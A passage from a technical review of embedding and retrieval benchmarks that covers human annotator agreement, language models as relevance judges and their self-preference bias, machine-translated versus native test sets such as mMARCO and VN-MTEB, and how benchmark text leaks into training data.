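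The best model's score fell outside the human confidence interval on 14 of the 26 tasks. For the clustering and reranking tasks with two annotators, though, this "interval" is just the range between the two people's scores, so it is very narrow when they happen to score alike. On Core17 it runs from 83.6 to 86.8, although the task has only 20 queries.

The researchers propose that leaderboards show human agreement next to model scores, which would help readers. They also suggest improving or removing tasks with κ below 0.4 or ρ below 0.6. This rule would apply to the emotion data, but also to the English sentiment data, whose labels the language models recovered almost perfectly, and to STSBenchmark, which the same paper lists among the reliable tasks.

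### Language models in the annotators' place

The language models' results are also evidence on whether they could do the annotators' work. The comparison leaves out clustering because El Assadi and colleagues struggled to get consistent groups from the models.

| Task type | People | Best language model | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 79.1 | 78.9 (GPT-5) | 80.3 |
| Reranking | 88.3 | 78.0 (Mistral Small) | 94.8 |
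| Similarity | 76.5 | 75.0 (Mistral Small) | 77.1 |
| Average of the three | 81.2 | 76.1 (GPT-4.1 mini) | not given |

The gap is small except in reranking. The researchers conclude that language models miss fine distinctions in relevance even where people agree, and that the models should assist human annotators instead of replacing them.

The reranking scores may not support this conclusion. The smallest embedding model in the study, with 22.7 million parameters, averaged 93.7 on the English reranking tasks, so the relevant documents must have been easy to pick out. GPT-5 averaged 75.1 on reranking overall, but it is unlikely to have understood the documents less well than a model that small. The format may have lowered its score, because the language models had to put a whole list in order, while people marked each document as relevant or not. Most automatic relevance labelling systems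 also judge one document at a time, and they have done better.

### How much do relevance assessors agree?

We can't expect a language model to match an assessor's labels more closely than another competent person would. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely people's labels match. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged passages from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with two people assigned to each of the 43 queries.

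Agreement with the original assessors was low. Cohen's kappa was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four relevance grades, and between 0.28 and 0.31 when the grades were reduced to relevant and irrelevant. One reason is that the track's queries come without a description of what the searcher wants. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone worried about a sibling's future speech problems. The other rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a medical reader who wanted only the specific types linked to the condition.

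Even so, the new labels put search systems in nearly the same order as the old ones, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.9. Disagreements partly cancel out over many queries. If changing the assessor shifts the difference between two systems by about 0.2 on a typical query, sometimes up and sometimes down, the average over n independent queries shifts by about 0.2/√n, which is 0.03 for 43 queries and 0.006 for 1,000. This holds only if the shifts don't consistently favor one system.

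Some systems did move a lot in Parry and colleagues' data, especially rerankers that use language models or learned from their output. The researchers also ranked passages by the new annotators' grades, as if the annotators were search systems, and scored that ranking against the original labels. Its nDCG@10 was about 0.81, and the best rerankers already reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 on this dataset would be predicting the original assessors' choices better than other experts can, which wouldn't necessarily make it better at search.

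### Evidence for language models as judges

The usual method is to give a language model the query, one document and a description of the grades, and ask for a grade. UMBRELA, an open tool that works this way, grew out of a method developed at Bing. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a study by Thomas and colleagues in which language models performed about as well as TREC's judges and much better than crowd workers.

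*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared UMBRELA's labels, made with GPT-4o, with those of TREC assessors on five years of the Deep Learning track. Their agreement on relevant versus irrelevant, measured by kappa, was between 0.42 and 0.50. The two sets of labels ranked the submitted systems similarly by mean average precision, with τ between 0.85 and 0.95. With mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the first relevant result, τ was between 0.77 and 0.87.

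On the 2019 data, UMBRELA's kappa was 0.50, compared with about 0.3 for Parry and colleagues' human annotators. But the human study left out many of the irrelevant passages, which are the easiest to agree on, and included everything the original assessors had found at least related. The difference in kappa therefore does not show that GPT-4o judges better than retrieval researchers.

A test on newer and harder queries gives similar results. The 2025 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, used requests of two or three sentences that cover several subtopics. Assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 by how many subtopics it covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares these grades with those from a group of language models on 22 requests.

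The same ten of the 46 submissions made up the top ten under both human and automatic grades, with the same two in first and second place. But the submission ranked fourth under human grades was eighth under automatic grades, and the one ranked ninth rose to fifth. GPT-4.1 also drafted the subtopics used for both sets of grades, which people then edited, and this may have made the grades more similar.

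Agreement on individual passages was much lower. Teams could also submit sets of grades to the track, and the best set matched the assessors on 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. Another set matched on nearly as many, 32%, but its kappa of 0.00 means it agreed with the assessors no more often than expected by chance.

Agreement with human labels also depends on the model. *TRUE* (2025) reports Spearman correlations of 0.965 to 0.988 on three datasets between system rankings based on human labels and those based on labels from Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama 3 8B, the correlation on one of these datasets was 0.847. Correlations for single topics were consistently lower than for whole rankings.

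### Where automatic labels go wrong

These results support using language models to separate strong systems from weak ones on average. They are weaker evidence for using the models to compare systems of similar quality or to identify the queries a system handles badly. Agreement with human labels can also depend on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* summarises studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections in which automatic and human labels gave similar rankings by nDCG@10, but not by precision or recall in the first ten results.

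A high correlation over a whole ranking can hide errors at the top, as with MMTEB's reduced corpora, because any reasonable judge will rank a good reranker above keyword search. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites τ values of 0.8 and higher, but also an argument that language models don't discriminate finely enough to replace human assessors entirely.

Some of the errors are also systematic. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) grouped similar query-document pairs from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. Disagreements between people and language models were concentrated in certain groups, especially queries that ask for definitions, concern policy or have several meanings. Automatic labels would be less reliable for a benchmark with many such queries than the averages suggest.

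Language models' grades also depend on things that should not affect them. According to *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), earlier studies found that the grades change with the wording of the instructions, and that adding query words to an irrelevant document can raise its grade. A model with this second weakness would favour systems that retrieve documents because they share words with the query. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduced a Portuguese test collection, therefore compares several combinations of model and instructions with human labels before relying on any of them.

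### When the judge and the tested model share an origin

Grading a document and ranking it are almost the same task, since both require estimating how relevant it is to a query. Suppose a reranker sorts documents by a grade g, and a benchmark maker uses the same g as the relevance labels. The reranker's order is then the best possible under those labels, so its nDCG@10 is 1 for every query with a document labeled relevant, even if most of the labels are wrong.

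A milder form of this problem can occur when the tested system and the judge are related but not identical. If both misinterpret a query in the same way, the tested system retrieves the wrong document and the judge marks it as relevant. An unrelated system that finds the right document loses points.

Meng and colleagues tested this with eight rerankers from three families, all trained on MS MARCO. They used each one to judge nine systems: keyword search alone, and keyword search followed by each reranker. The judges tended to give the highest scores to their own rankings and to those of rerankers in the same family. For example, the RankLLaMA-7B judge put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the RankLLaMA-13B judge reversed them, so at least one of the two orderings must be wrong.

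The bias also extended across model families. Judges based on monoT5 and RankLLaMA, which give scores without written reasoning, rated each other's rankings well but rated the reasoning reranker Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to keyword search alone. TREC's labels are an imperfect check because their pool is biased against Rank1.

An embedding model and the language model that judges it can have a common origin that is hard to see. Developers often build embedding models from language models. Qwen3-Embedding, for example, comes from the same family as the Qwen3 language models, so a Qwen3 judge might share some of its errors. Developers also use language models to write training queries, select matching passages and relabel non-matches. If the same model chooses the training pairs and later labels the test, the embedding model can learn that model's labeling biases without ever seeing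 a test item. The same risk applies to tests whose queries a language model wrote. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also considers documents written with a language model's help, which both rankers and judges may score differently from other documents.

Using several language models as judges reduces the influence of any one model but does not make the judges independent. Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fröbe and colleagues that found language models agree with each other more than with human assessors. Human labels on a sample of the documents are a better check, especially for documents where the judges' grades determine which of two systems scores higher.

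### A vendor's regrading of MTEB

ZeroEntropy, which sells embedding models and rerankers, reports on its page *MTEB* that it regraded 28 of the benchmark's retrieval datasets by having three language models each score relevance from 0 to 10. The company says that the new grades change the ranking of models considerably, and that its own model, zembed-1, is among those that gain.

Adding grades is reasonable, given the limits of binary labels. But the page gives no scores, does not name the judges and reports no comparison with human grades. The regrading also replaces both the binary labels with graded ones and the original annotators with language models, so a different ranking could come from either change.

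zembed-1's gain would be more convincing if the company showed that the model had not learned from grades by the same or related judges. Without that, the gain could be an example of the circularity that Meng and colleagues measured. An independent group could test this by having people grade a sample of the documents that moved zembed-1 up the ranking.

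## Does a machine-translated test measure the same thing as a native one?

Most languages have few datasets with human labels, because annotation is expensive and takes organising. Benchmark makers can create a test more cheaply by running an English one through translation software and keeping its labels. Native data is text first written in the language of the test. If translated and native tests rank models in the same order, benchmark makers could avoid paying for native data. Whether the rankings match depends on how much translation changes the texts and whether the models have already trained on the English original.

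### Why translate a test?

Some widely spoken languages depend on translated tests. Brazilian Portuguese has over 200 million speakers, but according to Stekel's *MTEB-BR* (2026), the Portuguese retrieval test that developers reported most often was a translation of MS MARCO. Vietnamese has over 100 million speakers, but most of its datasets covered a single task and subject when Pham, Luu and colleagues translated 41 English ones for *VN-MTEB* (2025). For Japanese, Chen, Handa and colleagues assembled eight similarity datasets, six of them machine-translated, in *Domain Adaptation for Japanese Sentence Embeddings with Contrastive Learning* (2025). They note that machine translation costs less than translating by hand or creating datasets from scratch.

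Translation also gives every language the same items. But if a model scores 60 on the English version of a test and 40 on the Vietnamese one, part of the gap may come from translation errors rather than the model's weaker Vietnamese.

### How mMARCO and VN-MTEB came about

mMARCO, which Luiz Bonifacio and colleagues released in 2021, consists of machine translations of MS MARCO's queries and passages. The Portuguese version that Stekel tested came from Google's translation service. mMARCO keeps the original relevance labels and their gaps, and it also contains translated training data. The Portuguese part has about 40 million training examples, each with a query, a matching passage and a non-matching one.

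Pham and colleagues translated datasets for six of MTEB's task types and filtered the results. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Select the source texts. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, identifies the language of each text, and only English texts stay in.
2. Translate. Aya-23-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, puts the texts into Vietnamese. Commercial models would have cost too much for a collection of this size.
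3. Check the language. The small model from step 1 confirms that the output is entirely in Vietnamese.
4. Compare the meaning. An embedding model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, embeds the original and the translation. Pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 drop out.
5. Grade the translation. A 70-billion-parameter language model for Southeast Asian languages explains its judgment, then grades grammar, names, numbers and links, fluency, and preservation of meaning. Translations with a low combined grade drop out.

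Pham and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold after testing 500 sentences from FLORES, a collection of professional translations. Correct translations mostly scored above 0.8, and unrelated or contradictory sentences mostly scored below it.

On average, about a third of the material did not survive:

| Task type | Datasets | Average share kept | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 15 | 66.0% | SCIDOCS, 40.0% | ArguAna, 92.1% |
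| Classification | 12 | 70.1% | Toxic comments, 57.1% | Banking questions, 94.6% |
| Pair classification | 3 | 67.2% | Tweet pairs, 55.9% | Duplicate product questions, 87.3% |
| Clustering | 5 | 75.4% | Stack Exchange titles, 67.4% | Stack Exchange posts, 88.2% |
| Reranking | 3 | 65.2% | SciDocs, 33.3% | AskUbuntu, 81.3% |
| Semantic similarity | 3 | 53.4% | BIOSSES, 47.0% | STSBenchmark, 65.7% |

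The paper reports an average of 72.0% for clustering, but that average includes a wrong figure for Twenty Newsgroups. The paper lists 58.9% for that dataset, whereas the item counts (45,034 out of 59,436) give 75.8%.

The filters removed the most from the science datasets, because scientific texts are hard to translate. A Vietnamese score on SCIDOCS covers only the 40% of items that the software translated well, so we can't compare it directly with an English score on all of them. Some of the filtered datasets are also very small. BIOSSES, for example, went from 100 sentence pairs to 47.

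The similarity filter may also favour one of the models being tested. Pham and colleagues use gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct to choose which translations to keep, then test the same model on them. The filter removes translations that this model places far from their originals, which probably include texts it represents badly in Vietnamese. The model had the best retrieval score of the 18 tested, 46.05, four points ahead of the next best. It may well be the best model for retrieval, but repeating the filtering with an unrelated model would show how much of its lead depends on the filter.

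Pham and colleagues also cite the similar word lengths of the original and translated texts as evidence of quality, and they attribute the similarity to both languages having Latin roots. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet but is not related to Latin, and similar word lengths would not show that a translation is correct.

### What changes in translation

Short queries give a translator little context. *CLIRudit* (Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière, 2025) tested the use of English keywords to search for French research abstracts. One method first translated the keywords into French with GPT-4o-mini, a language model. The model turned "Goose Bay", a town in Canada, into "Baie aux Oies", a literal translation that French texts don't use. In the query "beck, cosmopolitanism, culture", it translated "beck", a social scientist's surname, as "appel", French for "call". It translated "fair innings"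 as "juste part", although the French abstract uses the English term.

Valentini and colleagues were translating searches rather than making a test set, but translated tests also contain short queries. If "Goose Bay" is translated as "Baie aux Oies" in the query but left as "Goose Bay" in the passage, a model loses points for not finding a passage whose place name is no longer in the query.

Translation can also make a test easier. If an English query asks about renting a flat and the labelled passage is about renting an apartment, a model has to know that the two words mean the same thing. In Portuguese, both become "apartamento", so keyword search can find the passage. The test can instead become harder when software translates the query and the passage separately and picks a different word for the same term each time. Stekel lists "idiomatic flattening", in which plain expressions replace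 colourful ones, among the reasons for avoiding translated data, but does not measure how common it is.

Some labels no longer fit the text after translation. Annotators might rate two English sentences that differ only in "a guitar" and "the guitar" as very similar but not identical. Japanese has no articles, so both sentences may have the same translation, but the pair keeps its original rating. If a translator softens an insult, the text keeps its "toxic" label without the wording that justified it. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their translations do not reliably reflect formality or dialect.

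Translation can also cause grammatical problems, which *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) describes in multiple-choice tests for language models. Suppose a test asks whether "lamp" or "table" completes the sentence "The lamp didn't fit on the table because the ___ was too big." In Ukrainian, "lamp" is feminine and "table" is masculine, so the ending of "big" reveals the answer. Yukhymenko and colleagues also found that translating questions and answers separately produced grammatical mismatches in Global-MMLU, a widely used multilingual test. Embedding benchmarks rarely use fill-in-the-blank items, but their queries and documents are usually translated separately too.

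Even a perfect translation keeps the original's topics. One passage in the Vietnamese MS MARCO lists the railway stations near Buena Park in California, with street addresses. A text in the Vietnamese version of Touché, a debate collection, gives the career record of an American baseball player. FastText, a common tool for identifying languages, misidentified both as Korean, probably because so little of the text is ordinary Vietnamese. Few people in Vietnam would search for either, and a test made of such texts covers few of the places, laws and institutions they do ask about. Stekel's native tasks, by contrast, include questions on Brazilian income tax and central bank rules.

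### How well do translation checks work?

A bilingual reader can catch most of these errors. BEIR-PL, a Polish translation of BEIR, had a linguist and a researcher examine 100 random query-passage pairs. *ChemCLIR-Bench* (Astaraki, Khodadad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of chemical patents, used GPT 5.5 to translate 400 English abstracts into Chinese, and a native speaker compared 40 of them with the originals. The reviewer accepted 34 (85%) and rejected six, even though the average grades were 4.62 out of 5 for meaning and 4.75 for fluency. With only 40 abstracts checked, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

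The patents show that a strong recent model still makes errors in technical text. We can't infer mMARCO's error rate from them, because mMARCO is ordinary web text translated by a much older system.

Automatic checks cover every item but miss some errors. In back-translation, a common check, software translates the text back into English and compares the result with the original. This would miss the error in "Baie aux Oies", which translates literally back to "Goose Bay". Back-translation can also penalise a good translation that comes back in different words.

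*MMed-Bench-IR* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the open model NLLB-200 to translate 340 English questions into five languages, then checked the 1,700 translations by back-translation and by whether medical terms had survived. Only 152 passed both checks at the strict level, including two of the 340 Japanese translations. The researchers dropped 332 clear failures and kept the 1,216 in between.

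They also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 50 translations per language. One of the researchers separately checked the 50 French translations and found eight errors, seven of which Claude had caught. The last column of the table shows how well BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, found English passages using the questions.

| Language of the question | Translations judged accurate | BGE-M3, nDCG@10 |
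|---|---|---|
| English (original) | not applicable | 0.855 |
| Spanish | 100% | 0.836 |
| French | 86% | 0.823 |
| Russian | 92% | 0.798 |
| Japanese | 80% | 0.679 |
| Chinese | 78% | 0.620 |

The languages with the most translation errors also have the lowest scores, but these errors probably explain only part of the drop in Japanese and Chinese. If accurate translations did as well as the English questions and faulty ones scored 0, Japanese would get 0.855 × 0.80 = 0.68 and Chinese 0.67, close to their actual scores. By the same calculation, French would get 0.74, well below its actual 0.823, so faulty translations must often still lead to the right passages. Lee and colleagues advise treating the Japanese and Chinese scores as conservative.

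Stricter filtering does not always help. Chen and colleagues tried several cut-offs for back-translation, trained a model on each resulting dataset, and compared the models on native Japanese data. With DeepL's translations, the unfiltered set did better than any filtered one. Filtering also made the datasets smaller, so this result does not show that the removed translations were good. The researchers eventually dropped only translations that shared no words with the original after back-translation, and some that had come out untranslated.

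### Portuguese: translated MS MARCO against native retrieval

MTEB-BR has 22 Brazilian Portuguese tasks, six of them for retrieval, and excludes translated data. In an appendix, Stekel compares the native retrieval tasks with a translated test, the Portuguese mMARCO. The translated test used 150 of MS MARCO's development queries and a corpus of 30,000 passages, made up of the labelled passages and the top 200 keyword search results for each query. Stekel ran 73 open models on this test, 71 of which also had scores for native retrieval.

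The two rankings of these 71 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.84. Stekel then divided the models into three groups by the training data their developers declared, and calculated how many places each model gained or lost on the translated test. A model that ranks 20th on native retrieval and 14th on mMARCO, for example, gains six places.

| Declared training data | Average change in rank on translated MS MARCO |
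|---|---|
| Translated MS MARCO, including Portuguese | +6.2 |
| English MS MARCO | +1.2 |
| Neither | −3.2 |

Models that had trained on the translation gained most, as we would expect if exposure raised their scores. The smaller gain from English training also makes sense, because a multilingual model is supposed to give a text and its translation similar embeddings. If it does this for both a query q and a passage p, then

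cos(q in Portuguese, p in Portuguese) ≈ cos(q in English, p in English)

If a model embeds translations close to their originals, contrastive training that raises the similarity of matching English texts should also raise the similarity of their translations. Translating a test therefore doesn't make it new to such a model if it has trained on the original.

Two of Stekel's comparisons support this reading. In Serafim, a family of Portuguese models, only the versions trained on the Portuguese mMARCO did better on the translated test than on the native ones. A model whose developers had deliberately left out MS MARCO ranked lower on the translated test.

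The developers declared training on the MS MARCO dataset, but not specifically on the 150 test queries. This is in-domain training, meaning the training data came from the same source as the test. The study doesn't show that any test queries had leaked.

### Other explanations for the changes in rank

The two kinds of test also differ in subject. mMARCO contains general web searches, while five of the six native tasks cover specialised subjects: law, tax, banking, medicine and universities. Training on web searches in any language should help more with other web searches than with tax law, so a model could rank higher on mMARCO than on the native tasks even if translation and familiarity with the dataset had no effect. A fairer comparison would use native Portuguese web searches, but MTEB-BR has only one such set, Quati, with 50 queries.

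The group with the largest gain is also small. Stekel names two families in it, F2LLM and the retrieval versions of Serafim, which together have at most 12 models in the study. Models in a family share most of their training data, so the group is closer to two independent cases than to 12.

Stekel says the F2LLM models lead on the translated test at every size but are only average on native retrieval. The published scores don't support the second claim for the larger models. Averaged over the six native retrieval tasks, the three largest F2LLM models score between 0.658 and 0.675, compared with 0.676 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the open model with the best overall score. The larger F2LLM models therefore had little room to move up, and most of the group's gain probably came from smaller models.

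With 150 queries, chance also affects the scores. If single-query scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible with one labelled passage per query, a model's average has a margin of error of about 0.06. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models are tested on the same queries. But with 71 models ranked, small differences can move a model several places, and a sample of queries that happens to suit F2LLM would raise the whole family's scores. The three group averages are reported without margins of error.

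The last group's loss of 3.2 places needs no separate explanation. Changes in rank always add up to zero, so if some models move up, others have to move down.

Stekel calls the measured effect a lower bound because some models in the "neither" group may have had undisclosed training on MS MARCO, which would make the groups look more alike. But the difference in subject could make them look less alike, so the true effect of exposure may be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

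The correlation of 0.84 is also fairly high for two tests with different subjects. Across all 93 models in MTEB-BR, two native tasks of the same type have an average correlation of 0.67. Clustering tasks, which agree poorly with each other, lower that average, and a combined score over six tasks is less noisy than a score on one. Even so, the translated test predicts native retrieval about as well as we could expect from any single dataset.

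### Portuguese and the multilingual leaderboard

Stekel also compared the overall MTEB-BR ranking with MTEB's multilingual leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.75 across the 55 models on both. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B dropped the most, from third of the 55 on the multilingual leaderboard to 49th in Portuguese.

Stekel suggests that mMARCO and data taken from English dominate the multilingual leaderboard. But Enevoldsen and colleagues removed machine-translated datasets from their multilingual benchmark, so mMARCO is an unlikely cause. Stekel also attributes E5-Mistral's drop to 48th of the 55 to its English-only base network, Mistral-7B. That explanation doesn't fit either, because SFR-Embedding-Mistral and Linq-Embed-Mistral also build on Mistral and rank 10th and 15th of all 93 models in Portuguese. The multilingual ranking is an imperfect guide to Portuguese, but we can't determine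 from this comparison whether translation is the reason.

### Evidence that translation preserves rankings

Chen and colleagues conclude from their Japanese benchmark that machine-translated datasets are as reliable as human-annotated ones. Six of the eight datasets are machine translations of English similarity tests, JSICK is a human translation, and only JSTS is native. They observed the "same trend" on the machine-translated and human-annotated datasets but gave no correlation.

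In a rough calculation from their published scores for 26 models, the ranking on STS-B, the largest of the machine-translated sets, has a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking on the native JSTS. For the human-translated JSICK, the correlation with JSTS is only about 0.5, mainly because two Sentence-BERT models came first and fifth on JSTS but third from last and last on JSICK. In this case, the choice of dataset mattered more than whether a person or a machine had translated it.

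The finding is encouraging for machine translation, but many of the 26 models are variants of a few methods, and all of them predate the current generation of embedding models. Similarity tests also use single sentences, which are easier to translate than web pages, and they include no one-word queries.

Lee and colleagues ranked the systems on all 2,040 queries and again on the 1,708 left after removing failed translations, and they report a correlation of 1.0 between the two rankings. The smaller set makes up 84% of the larger one, and both include the 340 English originals. Filtering did not change the order of the systems, but the comparison doesn't show whether native queries would, because neither set has queries originally written in the other five languages.

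CLIRudit allows a more direct test of translation, although Valentini and colleagues made it for another purpose. Its articles have both French and English abstracts, so the same English queries can search either the articles' own English abstracts or machine translations of the French ones. The subjects and labels stay the same, and only the wording of the documents changes. The table shows nDCG@10 for six of the study's 12 systems. OpusMT is a small translation model that makes many more errors than GPT-4o-mini.

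| System | Published English abstracts | GPT-4o-mini's translation | OpusMT's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.638 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| SPLADE++ (keyword search with learned related terms) | 0.638 | 0.603 | 0.561 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.634 | 0.621 | 0.576 |
| Solon | 0.589 | 0.571 | 0.537 |
| BGE-EN-ICL | 0.570 | 0.536 | 0.442 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.558 | 0.523 | 0.480 |

BM25 is level with the best embedding model on the published abstracts but falls clearly behind on either translation. Keyword search does worse when a translator chooses a different word from the one in the query, while an embedding model can often still match the text by meaning. The published abstracts give keyword search an unusual advantage, though, because the queries are the keywords published with the same articles.

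Across all 12 systems, the ranking on the published abstracts correlates at about 0.94 with the ranking on GPT-4o-mini's translations and at about 0.84 with the ranking on OpusMT's. So a good translation mostly preserves the ranking, and does so better than a poor one. OpusMT works best on single sentences but had to translate whole abstracts here, so a better procedure might have narrowed the gap. These figures come from translating French into English, and the results may be worse for languages with less training data.

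### Why MMTEB left out machine translation

These correlations could justify using a translated test when a language has no other test. Translated tests are riskier in a benchmark that averages scores over many languages. If the benchmark includes translations of one English dataset into ten languages, it counts the same questions, subjects and missing labels ten times, and a model that has trained on the English original may score higher in all ten.

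Lee and colleagues' audit shows that translation quality also differs between languages. A model's Chinese score in a multilingual average may be low partly because the test was poorly translated into Chinese. Enevoldsen and colleagues wanted their main multilingual benchmark to test each language as its speakers use it, and leaving out machine-translated sets removes most of these problems. But a language that has only translated data for a task then goes untested on that task.

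Better methods may make translated tests more accurate. Yukhymenko and colleagues have a language model produce several translations of each item, rank them in several rounds and correct the top-ranked one. They change the order of the candidates between rounds because models tend to rank earlier candidates higher. They also translate each question together with its answer options so that the grammar matches. Such methods can prevent many errors in names and wording, but the test still covers the same topics as the English original.

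### Human translation

Professional translators avoid most of the errors above and still give every language the same items. FLORES contains about 3,000 sentences from English Wikimedia projects, which professionals translated into some 200 languages. Belebele adds 900 questions about FLORES passages, also translated by people, and covers 122 language variants. It can serve as a retrieval test, with the questions as queries and the passages as the corpus.

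Belebele's items are the same in every language, so a difference between two languages' scores is better evidence about the model than the same difference between two unrelated datasets. But all its passages were first written in English, so it has the same problem of foreign subjects as machine-translated tests. And if a model has seen the English questions and answers in training, that knowledge can carry over to the other languages too.

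Some recent benchmarks use translations that people had already made for other reasons. Examples include the bilingual abstracts in CLIRudit and the European patents in ChemCLIR-Bench, which the European Patent Office publishes with professionally translated claims in English, German and French. Astaraki and colleagues used the patents to compare searches within one language with searches across languages. The multilingual model e5-large-instruct ranked 63% of the relevant patents in its top ten when query and patent were in the same language, but only 12% when the languages differed. Differences in subject cannot explain the gap, because the patents have the same content in each language. But such documents exist for only a few languages and fields.

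### Native collections

Native collections can cover what people in a country actually ask about. Stekel's retrieval tasks include 598 questions from the public about income tax and 373 about Brazilian financial regulation. The regulation questions have to be matched with the central bank's published answers. MIRACL and MessIRve are earlier native collections for other languages. JSTS is part of a Japanese benchmark whose makers decided against translation because of cultural and social differences.

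The native tests are small. Quati has 50 queries, and two of Stekel's other retrieval tasks have corpora of only 244 and 500 documents, so the right document is much easier to find than in a web search. The tasks also differ between languages, so a model that scores 0.7 in Portuguese and 0.6 in Japanese isn't necessarily better at Portuguese.

It can also be hard to tell whether a text is native. Part of ChemCLIR-Bench comes from Google Patents, which labels each abstract's language but doesn't record whether someone wrote it in that language or translated it. Astaraki and colleagues therefore avoid calling these texts native. Native text can also be machine-generated. Stekel accepts one set of toxic and harmless sentences that a language model generated directly in Portuguese and people then checked.

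## By what routes does test text reach training data, and how is overlap found?

Stekel grouped the Portuguese models by whether their developers had declared training on MS MARCO, but test text can also reach a model through undeclared data. Web crawls pick up test documents, and files of question-answer pairs may contain test queries. Language models write training examples that imitate a test, and translation software reproduces test text in other languages.

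Contamination means that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. In-domain training on an official training split does not cause contamination if the training and test splits don't overlap.

### Seeing a document with or without its query

A retrieval test measures whether the right document p is closer to the query q than other documents are. In pretraining, the network is trained to predict the words of p, usually without q. The model may then represent p better because its training text included the names and terms in p. But a model trained on all of Wikipedia has also been trained on the wrong documents in a Wikipedia corpus, so p gains no particular advantage over them.

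Contrastive training changes the tested similarity directly. Suppose s(q,p) is 0.60, a wrong document n has a similarity of 0.65 to q, and the constant t is 0.05. The fraction inside the logarithm of the contrastive loss is then

exp(0.60/0.05) / (exp(0.60/0.05) + exp(0.65/0.05)) = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27

and the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. To lower it, training moves p towards q and n away, which can put p ahead of n. If q and p are a test item, training has optimised the comparison that the test later scores.

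A test document can also appear in contrastive training with a different query. If it is the matching text for a similar query, training may also move it closer to the test query. If it is a non-matching text, training may move it further from the test query, which would lower the test score.

When a benchmark uses found text, a web crawl may contain the query and the document on the same page. A Stack Exchange page has the question above its answers, and a code file has the docstring next to the function. Pretraining on such pages exposes the model to the pair but doesn't train the model to give the two parts similar embeddings.

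### Test documents in web crawls

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, took about 155 million English documents from Nemotron-CC, a filtered collection of web pages, and searched them for text from 32 benchmarks. They flagged 34,969 documents, or about 0.02%. (The paper prints 0.0002%, apparently because it put a percent sign on the fraction 0.0002.)

Two-thirds of the flagged documents (23,275) matched BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Many websites copy Wikipedia, so most of these matches are probably copies of the passages without the questions. Another 513 documents matched Belebele, which also serves as a retrieval test, and 51 matched FLORES.

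The search did not cover MS MARCO or BEIR's Wikipedia datasets. Their corpora consist of web and Wikipedia pages, so a large crawl probably contains many of their documents.

### Test queries and answers in fine-tuning data

ReasonRank, a reranker released in 2025, shows how test material can get into labelled training examples. Its developers evaluated it on BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 queries whose relevant documents are hard to find by shared words or similar meaning. To make training data for the same kind of search, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, used several sources:

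- For forum questions, they took queries from six Stack Exchange forums and downloaded the pages linked in accepted answers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then selected the relevant passages.
- For programming, they took problems from the LeetCode website as queries and searched BRIGHT's own LeetCode corpus for matching passages.
- For mathematics, they took queries from a separate collection of problems. Some of the passages came from a corpus of problems and solutions that BRIGHT's makers had built.

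This gave about 13,500 training examples, including some web searches from MS MARCO. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared them with BRIGHT's test data. Only 276 of the 148,107 different training documents (0.19%) were also correct answers in the test, but they included a correct answer for at least 283 test queries (20%).

Kim and colleagues also looked for test queries nearly identical to a training query. The table shows both results for 10 of BRIGHT's 12 subsets.

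| Subset | Test queries | With a near-identical training query | With a correct answer in the training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 103 | 62 | 0 |
| Economics | 103 | 33 | 0 |
| Earth science | 116 | 16 | 0 |
| Stack Overflow | 117 | 1 | 0 |
| Psychology | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Pony (a programming language) | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| LeetCode | 142 | 0 | 131 |
| AoPS (competition mathematics) | 111 | 10 | 94 |
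| TheoremQA, larger subset | 194 | 0 | 23 |
| TheoremQA, smaller subset | 76 | 0 | 35 |

In the LeetCode subset, the correct answers appeared in training with other queries, perhaps sometimes as irrelevant passages. This is weaker exposure than training on the test pairs themselves.

The biology result may be more serious than it looks from the zero in the last column. BRIGHT counts a document as relevant to a forum question if the answer cites it. Liu and colleagues also started from documents cited in answers, so both teams may have used the same web pages for the 62 repeated questions. If they split those pages into passages at different points, a search for identical documents would find nothing, even though the model had trained on a question together with text from a page its answer cites.

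ReasonRank is a reranker, but developers can also use its data to train embedding models. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports removing 133 possible overlaps with BRIGHT from 6,721 ReasonRank records before training. It adds that this screening does not prove the remaining records are free of test content.

### Training splits and imitations of benchmark tasks

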